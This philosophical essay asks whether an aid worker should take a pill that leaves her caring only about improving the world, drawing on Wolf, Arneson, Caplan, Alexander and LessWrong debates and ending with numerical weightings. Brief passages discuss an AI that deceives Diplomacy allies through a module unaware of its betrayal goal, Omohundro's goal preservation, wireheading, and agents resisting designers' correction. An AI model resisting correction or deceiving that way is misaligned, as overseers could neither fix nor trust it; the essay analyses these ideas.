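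Wolf described two kinds of saint. The *Loving Saint* finds her own happiness in other people's happiness, and so gladly gives up, say, playing the oboe. The *Rational Saint* still wants to play but, out of duty, does so only when morality allows it. Wolf suspected the Loving Saint of being blind to some of what life has to offer, and she thought the Rational Saint's self-denial might come from self-hatred or a fear of damnation.

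The pill would make the aid worker into something close to the Loving Saint, because she would no longer feel that she was giving anything up. If she lived the same way through willpower, she would be more like the Rational Saint. The strengthening pill would make her somewhat like that in the weeks when nets were rotting.

She wouldn't be exactly like the Loving Saint, though, because the pill guarantees a goal but not a loving temperament. She would be patient with a tiresome donor if that helped her raise money, but she might lie to him if that raised more. The criticism that the Loving Saint is too nice may not apply to her, but that hardly makes her more attractive.

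Wolf thought we can ask what it would be good for a person to be like from a non-moral point of view as well as a moral one, and that moral considerations don't automatically outweigh others. She didn't claim that saints are morally mistaken. So the aid worker could admit that the pill would make her morally better and still decline it, just as someone might turn down a second job while admitting that it would make her richer.

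Robert Adams (1984) replied in *Saints* that Wolf had the wrong idea of saints. He pointed to Francis of Assisi, Gandhi and Mother Teresa, who were nothing like the bland people she described. Francis was too eccentric to lack individuality, and Gandhi offended many people by being truthful when he might have been nice. Adams also thought that such people often have an unusual capacity for joy.

But he concluded that the real saints were not exactly moral saints in Wolf's sense, which limits how much they can reassure the aid worker. Francis loved God and sang, and nobody knows whether he would have been so interesting if he had cared only about other people's welfare.

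Other critics have replied that a Loving Saint would value the oboe, because she wants people to flourish, music is part of how people flourish, and she is a person too. The woman who has taken the pill could likewise count her own evenings at cards as a tiny improvement to the world, equal to a stranger's. Wolf anticipated this kind of reply and thought it gave the saint the wrong reason for playing. She borrowed a phrase from Williams, who imagined a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of them his wife. If he saves her because she is his wife and because morality permits husbands to do so, he has had "one thought too many". The aid worker's husband might feel the same if she had checked that loving him was good for the world.

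A blunter reply to Wolf is that being dull matters very little compared with a child's life. If the aid worker refused the pill because she wanted to remain good company, we would think badly of her. Wolf's argument is stronger when it concerns what she could no longer appreciate, rather than how appealing other people would find her.

### A pill for a happy man

These arguments mix the aid worker's loss with the children's gain. The philosopher Richard Arneson (2006) described a pill that lets us consider the loss separately. He supposed that he was married to Sam, committed to his family and friends, and dedicated to philosophy and mountain biking. The pill would erase all these desires at once and leave him wanting only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television.

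In *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, Michael St. Jules (2024) changed the example so that after taking the pill, the man wants only to know more about the world. He leaves Sam, his friends and his career, and lives modestly while reading about science all day. He is happy before the pill and has no false beliefs after it, and the pill raises his lifetime satisfaction on every subjective measure. If satisfaction is all that makes a life go well for the person living it, the pill is good for him.

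St. Jules denies this, provided the man cares more about honouring his attachments than about being more satisfied. The pill is worse by the standard of the attitudes he has now and would keep if he refused. Only the attitudes the pill would create favour taking it, and he will never have those if he refuses. So he is unlike a man who spends his pension at forty and neglects the wishes he will have at seventy.

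St. Jules accepts that someone who cared more about satisfaction than about Sam could reasonably take the pill. John Rawls called people like this "bare persons", because they would abandon any attachment or loyalty for a life with greater overall satisfaction.

St. Jules's argument rests on the principle that satisfying the preferences people have is good, but creating new preferences in order to satisfy them is not a further good. One could instead say that the man's two lives are too different to compare. In that case, as Arneson observed, if a friend swallowed the pill by accident, we should be neither glad nor sad for his sake. St. Jules objects that we would then have no reason to stop the accident. It would be odd to feel neutral on behalf of someone who was about to forget that he loved his wife.

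But *The Desire Machine* brings out a difficulty with St. Jules's emphasis on the desires a person already has. If we judge a change of desire by the desires that came before it, nearly every change looks like a mistake, and children who dream of being astronauts should never grow out of it. If we judge by the desires that follow, the best desires are the easiest to satisfy, and everyone should enter a machine that makes people want whatever actually happens. People in the machine would be perfectly satisfied, but they would have no motive to do anything and no objection to injustice.

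The paper's solution is that satisfying a desire benefits a person more if what she desires is more worth desiring. This explains why television is a poor exchange for Sam, although it is less clear what it implies about a life spent reading science. For the aid worker, the result is mixed. The one desire the pill would leave her is about as worthwhile as desires get, but her love for her husband was worthwhile too, and she would no longer benefit from satisfying it.

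Her pill may even be bad for her on the theories on which Arneson's pill is good for the person who takes it. Unlike his new desire, hers is hard to satisfy, because children will go on dying of malaria however hard she works. She could lose a happy marriage and spend the rest of her life wanting something she mostly fails to get.

This doesn't settle whether she should take it. People give kidneys to strangers, and nobody thinks the harm to the donor's health is a decisive objection. Unlike Arneson's pill, which benefits Arneson, hers would benefit the children. St. Jules's principle doesn't rule out her taking it either, because saving the children would satisfy a preference they already have, which is to live.

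The refuser therefore needs a reason beyond the harm the pill would do to her. She can say that she wants to keep loving her husband partly for his sake. After the pill, his loss would still matter to her, but no more than the same loss to anyone else. She now gives it much more weight and doesn't want to stop.

### Being content with limited altruism

A person who takes this position thinks that the children matter a great deal but are not all that matters, and she doesn't want a pill to change her mind. A LessWrong commenter defended this position as consistent in a discussion about whether to wish for better preferences. The commenter imagined someone afraid of water who sees a child drowning in a neighbour's pool. If this person cares about the child at all, they have a reason to wish the fear gone. Another participant agreed that they would want to lose an aversion that reflected none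 of their values, but said that no argument would make them accept a high risk of death for a stranger's child.

The first commenter wanted to be more altruistic, but granted that a person could coherently be content with limited altruism and decline a freely available pill for more. They didn't think this made the person's preferences good, since coherent preferences can still lead to bad outcomes. That seems right about the refuser so far, who isn't confused but may still be too selfish. It also matters that the aid worker gets a good deal from loving her husband, while the person at the pool gets nothing of value from fearing water.

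Some people would refuse a much milder pill. In a discussion of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find ways to do the most good, one participant imagined a pill that would let people work all day on helping others, sustainably and without changing how much they enjoyed it. The participant guessed that many effective altruists would think they ought to take it. But the participant would never take it and wouldn't feel bad about refusing, because they also cared about fun, peace and expressing their own values.

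The LessWrong post *saving the world sucks* goes further, claiming that there are "no bugs when it comes to values" and that people should care about exactly what they want to care about. Its author decided at twelve to save the world, because clever people on a website said to, and was miserable as a result. One reader replied that they had become much happier after they started trying to save the world, and another that real people will die if nobody tries to help.

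The claim that values have no bugs is less useful to the refuser than it looks. If it is true, somebody who wants to be rid of every desire but one has no bug either, so the refuser can't tell them that they are throwing away something precious. She does better to say that friendship and love are worth having. The author's own history helps her more. At twelve, the author apparently mistook a borrowed ambition for their deepest wish, and they later changed their mind. A child who had taken the pill at that age could not have given up the ambition merely because it made them miserable.

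The question about torture in the thread under *The curse of identity* tests how far someone would take the opposite view. Yudkowsky's original 2007 puzzle is only about whether fifty years of torture for one person would be worse than a vast number of dust specks. In the thread's version, the person answering would be the one tortured, and the defender of the pill still said yes.

To say yes, someone who cares only about a better world must also believe that enough tiny irritations can add up to something worse than fifty years of agony. The pill doesn't change the aid worker's opinion about this. If she thinks that no number of specks could outweigh the torture, she will still say no after taking it, because her own torture would make the world worse. If she thinks that the specks do add up, she will say yes, and fear for herself will give her no reason to refuse.

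Unlike someone who took the pill, someone who refused it can agree that the specks would be worse for the world and still decline to be the victim, because her own life matters to her as more than a small part of the total. Many people would find that reasonable. The same reason is harder to accept in the case of malaria, where the people she could have helped may die.

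## The case that behaviour shows what the person already wants

Those who would take the pill and those who would refuse it both assume that the aid worker really does want a better world. A commenter called muflax, the sceptic in the thread under *The curse of identity*, would not have taken her word for it. Sotala had described people who set out to serve a cause and end up doing whatever looks impressive. muflax thought that looking impressive was simply what these people wanted. Applied to the aid worker, the argument runs:

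1. An agent's goals are whatever its behaviour pursues.
2. In the week when the nets are rotting, the aid worker gives the keynote speech.
3. So she wants applause more than she wants the nets delivered, and she is mistaken about herself if she believes otherwise.

muflax defended the first premise by comparing a person to an algorithm. An algorithm is just its code, so it makes no sense to say that it does one thing but wants another. When another commenter offered to take a pill that would give them large-scale goals, muflax asked whether they didn't have it already. "There is no akrasia fairy that forces you to procrastinate", muflax wrote, *akrasia* being the philosophers' word for acting against one's own better judgement. Nobody has locked the aid worker out of the warehouse. If she wanted above all to save the nets, she would go there, and she wouldn't need a chemist. Announcing that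 she would swallow an imaginary pill costs her nothing and makes her sound devoted. muflax suspected that even believing in one's own grand goals is part of a strategy for gaining status, and one that works.

muflax raised a serious challenge. If behaviour doesn't settle what a person wants, what stops anyone from picking a goal she isn't pursuing and calling it her real one?

But if behaviour reveals goals, the aid worker's behaviour reveals that she wants to fight malaria as well as win applause. She took a badly paid job in malaria control, and she goes to the warehouse in some weeks. Sotala's history fits the argument poorly too. A man who wanted esteem above everything would have avoided a job that had him stumbling over his sentences in live interviews. If he could fail to win esteem while still wanting it, then her failure to deliver the nets doesn't prove that she doesn't want to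 deliver them.

### The machine that plays Diplomacy

muflax's best example was an AI that plays Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and are free to break them. The AI promises to be loyal and then betrays its allies, to its own advantage. Somebody reads the source code and finds that betrayal is one of its major goals, but that the part of the program that talks to the other players has no access to this fact. It makes its promises in good faith, so to speak, and is more convincing as a result.

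muflax asked whether anyone would call this AI faulty. A programmer could give the talking part access to the real goal, but then the AI would lie less well and lose more games. For muflax, an agent has a real problem only if it is bad at getting what it is after, and its beliefs about what it is after don't matter unless they get in the way. The ignorance of the talking part is therefore "a feature, not … a bug". By the same reasoning, the aid worker's sincere belief in her own altruism helps her win admiration, and there is nothing to repair.

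One commenter said that the AI might be doing exactly what its designer intended, but that the designer must have been stupid or cruel. Another said that the AI would take a pill that stopped it betraying people. This is plausible only if the part of the AI that talks, which has been promising loyalty all along, gets to decide. The rest of the program would have every reason to refuse the pill.

The example is persuasive because a Diplomacy program has the obvious purpose of winning, but the aid worker has no designer whose purpose she ought to serve. muflax replied to a similar objection that a person is nothing except her design, and that evolution did not fail to build some ideal version of her. That may be true, but it is a different argument from the first. Natural selection favours traits that lead to descendants. If the aid worker has decided not to have children, her design and her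 behaviour imply different goals, and muflax would have to choose between them.

A commenter wrote that they wanted people to do charity work and didn't much care whether those people gained status, so it was useful to help the part of the mind that wanted the same thing. Somebody objected that this was coercion, because if a volunteer's actual goal is to look charitable, persuading her to do humble work that nobody notices harms her for the sake of the persuader's goals. On muflax's view this objection is correct, so the aid worker's friends wrong her when they urge her to go to the warehouse. Most people would say that the friends are reminding her of something she cares about.

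muflax did try to say what a real conflict would look like. There might be two agents in one person, the first good at getting what it wants, the second weak and under the impression that it is the first. The second would keep complaining that it never made progress. muflax thought this unrealistic, but PJ Eby replied that it was a pretty good description of normal human behaviour when the two agents' goals diverge.

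### The master and the slave

Two years earlier, Wei Dai (2009) had posted a more detailed model of this kind on LessWrong, in *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences*. It describes an agent made up of two smaller ones. The *master* stands for the unconscious parts of a mind, and wants health, sex, status and power. The *slave* stands for the conscious parts, and wants pleasure, freedom from pain, and whatever else the master has given it to want. Only the slave can act, but the master controls it by rewarding and punishing it, and by rewriting its final goals when circumstances change.

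The slave is unaware of this. In Wei Dai's example, a number theorist suddenly feels that abstract mathematics is a waste of time and that he should go into politics and philanthropy, without knowing that the master has found a better route to status. Such a person can honestly claim to want power only for altruistic reasons, but may well lose interest in altruism once his power is secure.

The model draws on the economist Robin Hanson, who has long argued that people hide their self-interested motives from themselves because someone who believes her own noble story tells it more convincingly. But its account of the aid worker is more charitable than muflax's. In the model, the slave really does want a better world for its own sake. She just doesn't know why she wants it or how long the wish will last.

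If the model is right, it isn't obvious who is being offered the pill, although the slave hears the offer and answers it. Wei Dai listed three ways to decide whose preferences count, and each leads to different advice for the aid worker.

The first is to treat the master and slave as one individual. The master's goals are then the person's real ones, and the slave's are only means to them. On this reading the aid worker has no final goal of improving the world. A pill that removed every other final goal would leave her with none, so she should obviously refuse it.

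The second option is to count only what the slave wants, perhaps because the slave is the conscious part. Wei Dai pointed out that the slave has day-to-day control and could overthrow the master, for instance by programming an altruistic AI and starting it before the master could delete the slave's altruism. Taking the pill would be a less dramatic way to do this. But the pill would also have to disable the master, which could otherwise soon give the slave a new passion and undo the effect.

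Wei Dai worried that under this option the answer would depend on when somebody asked, because the slave's goals are unstable. That much randomness seemed wrong to him. A commenter disagreed, saying that people often fall in love partly by chance and, on reflection, want the person they love no less for that. The aid worker could say this about her husband, whom she might have met only because a train was late, and about her concern with malaria.

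The last option is a compromise between the two. Wei Dai thought this was closest to Hanson's position, though he admitted he didn't understand the reasons for it. The replacing pill would be a strange compromise because the master would get nothing, and the strengthening pill is much nearer to being one.

Wei Dai called his model a toy and said that it ignores akrasia completely. That is a large omission here, because in the model the slave decides what to do, so an aid worker who means to go to the warehouse but gives the speech instead must have stopped wanting to go. One commenter noted that if the master could adjust pain to suit its purposes, torture wouldn't hurt, since the pain doesn't help the victim's status. They also thought a status-seeking master would be unlikely to choose mathematics, and suggested that human obsessions are misfirings of a general tendency to become absorbed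 in whatever one's society encourages. If so, the aid worker's altruism may just be something she picked up and now cares about, rather than a way of serving a hidden master.

Others questioned whether anyone can infer goals from behaviour. A thermostat's goal is easy to infer, because one can predict nearly everything it does by assuming that it is trying to reach a set temperature. A person's goals are harder to infer, because her actions also depend on her beliefs. The aid worker might give the speech because she loves applause, or because she wrongly thinks that a donor in the audience will pay for twice as many nets. One commenter suspected that two agents with different preferences could behave identically in every situation. That is too pessimistic about the aid worker, since one could tell her that the donor has cancelled and see whether she still gives the speech.

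### At gunpoint

Sotala argued that a paraplegic's failure to walk doesn't show that he doesn't want to. Someone in the thread replied that preferences are different from constraints and referred Sotala to the economist Bryan Caplan.

Economists explain a person's choices by what she can do (her budget constraint) and what she wants (her preferences). In *The Economics of Szasz*, Caplan (2006) used this distinction to defend the psychiatrist Thomas Szasz, who held that mental illness is a myth. Caplan argued that most mental illnesses change only what people want, whereas flu and paralysis reduce what they can do. He described alcoholism as an unusually strong preference for alcohol over other goods. He described attention deficit hyperactivity disorder as a strong dislike of work and a strong taste for variety, and remarked that nobody accuses a boy with that diagnosis of forgetting to play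 video games.

Caplan proposed the *gun-to-the-head test* for doubtful cases. If pointing a gun at an alcoholic makes him stop drinking, he was able to stop all along and preferred not to. Caplan thought that much weaker incentives would usually work, and cited research in which many heavy users of alcohol and drugs gave them up for a moderate payment. Some drinkers say they wish they could stop, and he wrote that expressing regret is "an excellent way to deflect social and legal sanctions". The aid worker's regrets about the keynote speech might be useful to her in the same way.

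Sotala accepted the distinction and sorted his own examples by it. He said that someone who does prestigious charity work may simply prefer it. But he classed a student who struggles to study as constrained, because the student needs far more time and energy to do the same work than someone whose conscious and unconscious goals agree. muflax replied that the student dislikes studying, for good reasons, and exaggerates the pain because appearing to struggle is useful.

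The gun-to-the-head test doesn't settle this dispute. A student at gunpoint would sit down and open the book, but he might still take an hour over each page. Caplan's own account of flu allows for such constraints, since a patient who can still walk, but more slowly, has lost some ability, even though a threat might get him out of bed too.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2015), in *Contra Caplan on Mental Illness*, attacked Caplan's distinction between preferences and constraints. Alice has depression and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and Bob is an energetic executive who has flu this week. Both would like to work long hours, but they can't concentrate, go home early and spend the evening in bed. Caplan would say that Alice has unusual preferences and Bob faces a constraint, even though they behave the same way. Alexander also described someone who goes to work after an hour's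 sleep. In a sense this person prefers a nap to doing the job well, but nobody would congratulate him on getting what he prefers. He would say that he had a problem and needed more sleep.

Alexander thought the charge of pretence was even less convincing. He imagined a recovering alcoholic who attends meetings three times a week for three years, gets drunk once, and is so ashamed that he tries to kill himself. If the meetings and the shame were a cover for one evening's drinking, they would be part of an enormous web of lies. Alexander joked that, by that standard, Caplan's career as a libertarian might be a cover too. A commenter in the LessWrong thread had made a similar suggestion about muflax, who kept claiming to be confused by Sotala's essay. The commenter suggested that muflax might really think Sotala was wrong, and feel confused because it was safer than saying so.

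In his reply, *Scott Alexander on Mental Illness*, Caplan points out that saying you can't come to a party when you don't want to is hardly an elaborate deception, and that heavy drinkers may use the excuse of disease so casually that it doesn't feel like deception. He adds that if society treated people like him harshly unless they called themselves libertarians, it would be reasonable to doubt his sincerity when he did. So we should be more suspicious of a declaration the more it is rewarded. That is a reason to doubt anyone who announces on LessWrong that they would take the pill, but much less of a reason to doubt an aid worker who tells only her sister.

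Caplan also insisted that wishing for different preferences doesn't make the present ones a disease. He bet that most gay teenagers would still take a pill that permanently removed their same-sex attraction, and asked whether that would show they were sick. It clearly wouldn't, since the choice might mainly reflect how other people treat them. Someone who wants to lose her love of applause could likewise be responding to other people's disapproval. In a post on Econlib, Caplan calls these wishes *meta-preferences* and says that people with clinical depression would almost surely rather have a different preference, but that the one they have is still theirs.

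This helps the sceptic less than it seems to. Caplan gives good reason to think the aid worker's love of applause is a real preference. But he also allows that she can sincerely wish she didn't have it, and that wish is enough for a person to want the pill. muflax's argument ruled out such a wish.

His test even suggests that she doesn't already have the pill. A gunman could make her go to the warehouse, so going was always something she could do. But if he ordered her to stop wanting applause or loving her husband, she could only pretend to obey. She may be able to choose what she does in a given week, but she can't choose what she wants, at least not at a moment's notice, and the replacing pill changes what she wants. muflax's claim is more plausible about the strengthening pill, which changes only which goal she acts on.

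### One morning or every morning

muflax had a further argument. If people who act against their better judgement would reliably take a pill for it, self-help should work, because a self-help method is a kind of pill. But people often get results from a method and then give it up.

Eby had also noticed that people generally stop using techniques that work, and are often puzzled about why. He compared self-help to a daily pill that people start forgetting to take, yet he concluded that they would take the real pill. The only remedy he knew was for people to become clear about their hidden goals and resolve the conflict between them. Another commenter added the more mundane explanation that self-help, unlike swallowing a pill, takes a lot of work, and people can't easily tell whether a goal they have never reached will be worth it.

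The aid worker's chance of completing the treatment depends heavily on the number of doses. Suppose her wish for a better world is stronger than her competing wishes on nine mornings out of ten, and each morning is independent of the others. She has a 90 per cent chance of taking a single permanent dose, but only about a 4 per cent chance (0.9³⁰) of taking a daily pill for thirty days running. An observer who saw only the unfinished packet might decide that she had never sincerely wanted a better world, even though that was her stronger wish on most days.

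A single dose can mislead in the other direction. If the wish is strongest on only one morning in ten, someone who offers her the pill that morning, perhaps just after she has visited a children's ward, will see her swallow it without hesitation. A fairer test would be to offer it on several ordinary days and give her the dose only if she kept saying yes. The master-slave model also predicts that if the master needs time to rewrite the slave's goals, people who have to wait a week for the dose should change their minds more often than people who get it at once. Ordinary cold feet would have the same effect, so this result wouldn't prove the model correct.

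Caplan argued against the idea of divided minds by pointing out that stickK.com, a website where people can stake money on keeping their resolutions, is tiny. He thought it would be a technology giant if people were really in conflict with themselves. But people can bind themselves without a website, by leaving their credit card at home or telling their spouse to hide the biscuits. They also have to renew the stake with each new resolution, which is when Eby would expect them to lose interest.

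### With nobody watching

Some behaviour helps distinguish a sincere wish from a display. One commenter in the thread said that a person can truly care about a cause but care more about being lazy. Another said that such a person would use their few energetic hours to find the best charity, set up the largest monthly donation that let them stay idle, and go back to the sofa. Someone who only wanted to seem caring would be more likely to turn up at events.

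Automatic giving is a fairly good sign that someone wants to help, because it brings so little admiration. A commenter guessed that most people would be less impressed by someone who had given $50 a month for a year than by someone who had written a single cheque for $500, although the first person had given $100 more. If the aid worker has given this way for years and never mentions it, that is better evidence of what she wants than anything she says about the pill.

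But secrecy can also be a display. One commenter described people who tell their comrades as little as possible about their work, because work brings more prestige when others seem to discover it by accident. Keeping quiet also lets them play the martyr later, by revealing how much they did without anybody knowing. Another commenter said he haggled with a poor shoeshine boy in the Dominican Republic until the boy agreed to clean three pairs of shoes for seven pesos instead of thirty, then left a few thousand pesos inside the shoes. He looked like a miser at the time, but he later told the story on LessWrong, which may have helped his reputation.

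A woman could take the pill in secret and still be doing it to think of herself as a saint. She could enjoy her own nobility until the pill took effect, but not afterwards, so taking it would be a poor choice if she wanted only to admire herself.

A stricter test would make the aid worker look bad whatever she chose. Suppose her colleagues will believe she was offered the pill and laughed at it, even if she takes it. If she still takes it, she can't be doing so to win their esteem. But it would be a mistake to ruin her reputation beforehand in the belief that, with no hope of admiration, she must act from purer motives. A commenter who had seen somebody try this said it produced a stressed, resentful person desperate to avoid more shame.

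Refusing the pill is harder to interpret than taking it. If the aid worker declines the replacing pill in private, she may be protecting her marriage or her Sunday card game, so her refusal is weak evidence of how much she wants the nets delivered. The strengthening pill would be a better test, because she could take it and keep both. If she also refused that pill in private, with no risk to her reputation, muflax would have a much stronger case than the keynote speech provides.

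## How a person with several goals would weigh the offer

If the aid worker wants both to keep her marriage as it is and to get the nets delivered, she has to weigh one against the other. A well-known argument that rational agents don't agree to changes in their own goals seems to make this weighing unnecessary.

### Gandhi and the murder pill

The usual illustration is a story about Gandhi. Someone offers him a pill that would make him want to kill people. He knows what the pill does, so he expects that he would murder somebody if he took it. He refuses because he thinks murder is terrible. The murderer he would become might be content with the change, but Gandhi judges the result by the values he has when he hears the offer.

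The general argument comes from *The Basic AI Drives*, a 2008 paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. He argued that any sufficiently intelligent system would tend to keep its goals, since it is more likely to reach a goal if its future self is still working towards it. This tendency is called *goal preservation*. *Instrumental succession* explains that by a "drive" Omohundro meant a tendency, not a psychological state. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to examine goal preservation and found that even an agent with randomly selected desires has some bias towards preserving them.

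A person's other goals can outweigh a bias. In the LessWrong post *Gandhi, murder pills, and mental illness*, erratio (2010) compared Gandhi with Charlie, who is very depressed and certain that life is meaningless. Charlie refuses a pill that would end his depression permanently and without side effects, because he doesn't want his future self to live under the delusion that everything is fine. He reasons just as Gandhi does, and erratio asked why people still feel that the two cases differ. A commenter called Alicorn answered that it depends on what else Charlie cares about. If he loves his family and his depression is hurting them, he already has a reason to take the pill.

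Another LessWrong post, *Self-modification, morality, and drugs*, uses the example of hay fever. People with hay fever gladly take a drug that stops their bodies reacting to pollen, but they wouldn't shut down their whole immune system, which also fights real infections. By that comparison, the replacing pill is like shutting down the immune system, because it removes the aid worker's craving for applause along with every other goal except improving the world.

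One commenter on that post asked what Gandhi should do if somebody were certain to kill twenty people unless he took the murder pill. The commenter thought Gandhi would probably still refuse, because after taking it he would spend the rest of his life trying to do harm. But if he were so frail that he could manage only one murder, his horror of killing would be a reason to take the pill. Under the argument, Gandhi should judge the pill by his present values, and doing so can sometimes give him a reason to give those values up.

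### Three ways to value the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out mathematically when an agent will keep its goals. Their agent is an idealised program that chooses one action after another. At each step a *utility function* gives what has happened so far a score between 0 and 1, and the agent tries to make the total as large as possible, counting later scores for less. It can also replace its own utility function. They compared three versions:

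- The *hedonistic* agent scores each future moment with whatever utility function it will have by then.
- The *ignorant* agent scores the future with its present utility function, but assumes it will go on choosing as it does now, whatever it does to itself.
- The *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, and correctly predicts that it would choose differently after a change.

Their example is a program that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that gives every situation a score of 1. If each score counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the largest possible total is 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. The hedonistic agent uses the bug to get this total and never needs to win another game. The ignorant agent sees no difference between using the bug and not using it, so it may damage itself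 by accident. The realistic agent predicts that after the change it would make arbitrary moves and lose, which is bad according to its current utility function, so it doesn't use the bug.

Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent that starts out choosing optimally makes only harmless changes to itself, such as ones that speed up its calculations. They also noted that if its designers gave it the wrong goal, the agent will resist their attempts to correct the mistake.

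A hedonistic aid worker would refuse a pill that left her with one goal so hard to satisfy, but would enter the machine that makes people want whatever happens. An ignorant aid worker might take the replacing pill without much thought, assuming she would still hurry home on her anniversary. Only a realistic aid worker judges the pill's effects on her life by what she wants now.

But the theorem doesn't show that she should refuse, because it assumes an agent that always carries out the plan it judges best. An aid worker like that would have no use for the pill. If spending every week in the warehouse were the best plan by her present standards, she would do it and go on loving her husband. The real aid worker gave the keynote speech while the nets rotted, so taking the pill might bring her closer to what she now thinks best than refusing it would.

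The theorem also assumes that the rest of the world doesn't react to the agent's changes to itself. A commenter on erratio's post described a case where it would react. Alex has a talent for painting but cares only about how much good music people compose, and Beth has a talent for composing but cares only about paintings. They would both want to trade goals, because Beth would then compose and Alex would paint, as each had wanted the other to do before the trade.

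Most importantly, the theorem starts with a single utility function. This function can cover any number of goals, but only once somebody has decided how much each one counts, which the aid worker has not yet done. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) criticises the habit of picturing an intelligent agent as pursuing one overriding goal, and holds that agents with many values need trade-offs, compromises or even random choices.

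### Putting numbers on the offer

Suppose a person with several goals tries to weigh the offer. Let A measure how well the rest of her life would serve her wish for a better world, and let R measure how well it would serve everything else she now wants. She weights the two equally, so she values a life at 0.5A + 0.5R. All the figures are invented.

Without the pill, her life scores 40 for A and 60 for R, which makes it worth 50. With the pill, A rises to 75 and R falls to 20. R doesn't fall to zero because she would keep whatever comforts helped her work. That life is worth 47.5 to her, so she refuses the pill.

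The pill would have to raise A above 80 to change her answer. She would also accept the pill as it stands if she gave A a weight above 8/15, or about 0.53. A colleague who gave A a weight of 0.55 would value her own life at 49 without the pill and 50.25 with it, so she would accept the pill even though her priorities are nearly the same.

Gandhi's decision is simpler, because his pill goes against the value that dominates his judgement and offers him nothing he wants in return. The aid worker's pill serves one of her present values at the expense of the others. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes a similar point about self-preservation: staying alive may help with one of an agent's goals, but whether it serves the whole set depends on what the other goals are and how much they weigh. Likewise, keeping her love for her husband serves the aid worker's marriage, but it may not serve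 everything she wants taken together.

### Half a tablet

Now suppose the chemist offers to cut the pill in half. Half a dose would weaken her other desires without removing them. It would give her 62 for A and 45 for R, which is worth 53.5 by her present weights and so better than no pill. But it would also change her weights to 0.75 for A and 0.25 for R.

| | A | R | Worth to her now (weight on A 0.5) | Worth to her after half a dose (weight on A 0.75) |
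|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pill | 40 | 60 | 50 | 45 |
| Half dose | 62 | 45 | 53.5 | 57.75 |
| Full dose | 75 | 20 | 47.5 | 61.25 |

After half a dose, she would prefer the full dose, at 61.25 against 57.75, so she would take the other half. That would give her a life she values today at only 47.5, which is worse than if she had never met the chemist. The rise from 53.5 to 57.75 doesn't make up for this, because it comes entirely from the change in her weights, and only a hedonistic agent would count it as a gain.

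An aid worker who wrongly assumed she could stop at the half dose would take it. A realistic one would foresee taking the other half too and refuse, even though she ranks life on the half dose as the best of the three. She could have that life only if she prevented herself beforehand from taking the rest, perhaps by watching the chemist flush it away. If she weren't sure this precaution would work, she could still accept as long as its chance of working was better than 5 in 12, or about 42 per cent.

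The problem would disappear if the half tablet gave her the same results but raised the weight on A only to 0.65. She would then value the half dose at 56.05 and the full dose at 55.75, so she would stop at half. She would want the rest only if the weight rose above about 0.66.

Greg Egan's short story *Axiomatic*, which Richard Kennaway summarised under erratio's post, has a similar plot. A committed pacifist wants to kill the robber who shot the woman he loved, so he buys a drug that will temporarily make him believe that people are just meat, and he kills the robber. Kennaway and another commenter disagreed about why he fired, but by Kennaway's account the story ends with the man intending to get a permanent version. He had not set out to change his outlook for life when he bought the first dose to get revenge.

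Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* splits Gandhi's pill into a series of smaller ones. Someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him one per cent less reluctant to murder. He could do a lot of good with the money and would still be very peaceable, so he accepts. Then he gets the same offer again. The original Gandhi might have wanted to stop after five pills, but by the time he is offered a sixth, he is slightly less peaceable and may no longer want to stop. Alexander suggests choosing a conspicuous stopping point in advance and never crossing it. He calls it a Schelling fence, after the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people settle on the same option because it stands out.

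A fence can work for Gandhi because, after five pills, he still dreads becoming a murderer and can see that if he takes a sixth, he will have no better reason to refuse a seventh. It works less well for the aid worker because, after half a dose, she wants to care only about improving the world, which she used to dread. Half a tablet is an obvious place to stop, but she would need the chemist's help to stop there.

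The philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum argues that it must be permissible to choose something other than what we most prefer at the moment, and that we must sometimes do so. In *Rational Powers in Action III*, he considers someone who would always rather listen to the radio a little longer. If being rational meant always taking the preferred option, this person would never achieve a longer-term aim that had no exact deadline.

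Tenenbaum's principle would help an aid worker who took the pill in a hundred drops, each with an effect too small to notice. No single drop would end her marriage, so she could always prefer one more. The principle would permit her to stop while she still wanted a good marriage. But the drops would gradually weaken that desire, so she should stop early.

### Two advocates

She could add up weighted scores, or ask two friends to settle the matter for her, one speaking for the children and the other for everything else she wants.

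Suppose each friend can veto any change that leaves his side worse off than it is now. The friend who speaks for her other desires blocks both the full dose, which would cut R from 60 to 20, and the half dose, which would cut it to 45, so she takes no pill. The veto protects her card game as firmly as her marriage, because this friend could block a change that lowered R by only one point and raised A by fifty.

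A veto also favours whatever situation she is already in. If she had taken the full dose and somebody offered her an antidote, the friend speaking for the children would block it, because A would drop from 75 to 40. Much also depends on how many friends she invites. If one of them spoke only for her love of applause, he could block even the strengthening pill.

The friends might find something better than any of the tablets. She could let a colleague choose her assignments whenever nets are at risk, and give her speeches in the quiet weeks. Suppose this arrangement scores 55 for A and 60 for R. It helps the children a good deal without setting back her other desires, so neither friend objects. By her own weights it is worth 57.5, more than any dose. As long as something like it is available, the replacing pill has to be better than that arrangement, not just better than her present life.

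If the friends bargain, each will want to gain something. Suppose a second version of the arrangement also keeps her Sundays free for cards, and scores 52 for A and 62 for R. By her weights it is worth 57, slightly less than the first. But the mathematician John Nash proposed that bargainers should choose the option that maximizes the *product* of their gains over having no deal. The first version gains 15 for A and nothing for R, for a product of zero. The second gains 12 and 2, for a product of 24, so it is the better choice under Nash's rule.

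The result of bargaining depends on what happens if the friends can't agree. If she carries on as before, no dose of the pill is acceptable to both. But suppose without a deal she would spend the next few years too guilty to enjoy her marriage and too miserable to work well, with 35 for A and 40 for R. Then even the half dose, at 62 and 45, would be better for both. So an aid worker in serious conflict with herself has more reason to bargain over the pill than one who is fairly content.

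### Nets and evenings on one scale

The weighted sum depends on units that nobody has defined. Suppose she decides to count altruistic results in points half the size, so that every A score doubles. Her life without the pill now scores 80 and 60, for a weighted sum of 70. With the full dose it scores 150 and 20, for a weighted sum of 85. The outcomes for her husband and the children are the same as before, and the weights are still equal, but she now takes the pill.

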